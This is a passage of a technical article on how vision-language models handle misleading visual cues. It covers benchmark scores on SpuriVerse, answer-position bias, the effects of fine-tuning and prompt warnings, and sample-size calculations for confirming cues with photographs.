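| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

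All 15 models did worse than guessing on the photographs. The rank correlation between accuracy on photographs and on generated pictures is only 0.47, but it rises to 0.71 without GPT-4o, which came third on the generated pictures and joint last on the photographs. GPT-4o ranked low on the photographs because every one of them was a photograph it had already failed on. It got 15 per cent right when asked again, so some of the original errors were due to chance.

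Even that figure may partly reflect the questions rather than the pictures. According to *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025), more than 60 per cent of SpuriVerse's correct answers are option B, so a program that always answered B would beat all 15 models. A model with a slight preference for B would score higher on both the photographs and the generated pictures, which would make the two rankings more alike. Comparisons of generated pictures with and without the cue are less affected by this problem, because the question and options stay the same.

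Fine-tuning on the generated pictures improved accuracy on photographs with cues that the models had not seen in training, from 41.6 to 80.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-11B and from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading cues. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points, and a model that had only learned to favour option B would show the same pattern. Shuffling the options before fine-tuning would distinguish between these explanations.

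Warning the models in the prompt about spurious features avoids this difficulty, because the models are not trained on the answers. The warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16 to 42 per cent on the photographs and from 43 to 58 per cent on the generated pictures. The two other models tested also improved on both, so here the effect on the generated pictures matched the effect on photographs in direction but not in size.

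No SpuriVerse results appear to be available for models released in 2026. The closest recent figures are for MM-SpuBench. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.8 per cent on that benchmark and the older LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 59.7 per cent. The benchmark tests whether a model can say which feature best identifies an object. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can choose the wrong feature in this test and still use the right one to recognise the object.

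Newer and larger models will not necessarily do better. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 CLIP-type models. When only size differed, larger models were 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2 points less accurate on the worst group of UrbanCars, a test with misleading backgrounds and objects.

### Confirming a cue with photographs

Generated images are cheap enough for a broad search, and photographs can then confirm the few cues that matter most:

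1. Generate images with and without many suspected cues, using at least two generators, and rank the cues by their effect.
2. For each important cue, decide on the smallest effect in photographs that would justify action. The effect measured on generated images is a poor guide, because the largest of many measured effects is usually an overestimate.
3. Calculate how many photographs are needed to detect an effect of that size.
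4. Collect them from a source like the one the classifier will face, without using any classifier's errors to choose them. Filtering by errors lowered accuracy even on ordinary ImageNet photographs.
5. Have people who have not seen the predictions check both sets for the cue and the class object.
6. Run the classifier and report the difference with its margin of error, whatever the result.

Let p₀ be the error rate expected without the cue and p₁ the rate with it. The number of photographs needed of each kind is roughly

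n = 7.85 · [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₁ − p₀)² + 2 / (p₁ − p₀).

This gives an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and the last term corrects for the Fisher test being conservative.

| Rate without the cue, per cent | Rate with the cue, per cent | Photographs of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 48 |
| 2 | 12 | 119 |
| 2 | 7 | 306 |

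For example, to test whether feeders raise the rate of "hummingbird" labels from 2 to at least 12 per cent, a tester needs 119 photographs of gardens with an empty feeder and 119 of gardens without a feeder. Testing ten cues with a strict correction for the number of tests takes about 70 per cent more photographs per cue.

Rare errors may be impractical to confirm with photographs. If the classifier mistook photographed flies on flowers for bees as rarely as it did generated ones (0.72 per cent of the time), and almost never mistook other flies for bees, the tester would need about 1,100 photographs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of seeing the six errors needed for statistical significance.

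To confirm a ranking, the tester should run both classifiers on the same photographs and count those that mislead only one of them. If 14 mislead only classifier A and 4 mislead only classifier B, the p-value is 0.03. No sample can show that two rates are exactly equal, but with about 370 photographs the tester can check whether a rate near 60 per cent on generated images holds for photographs to within about 5 percentage points.
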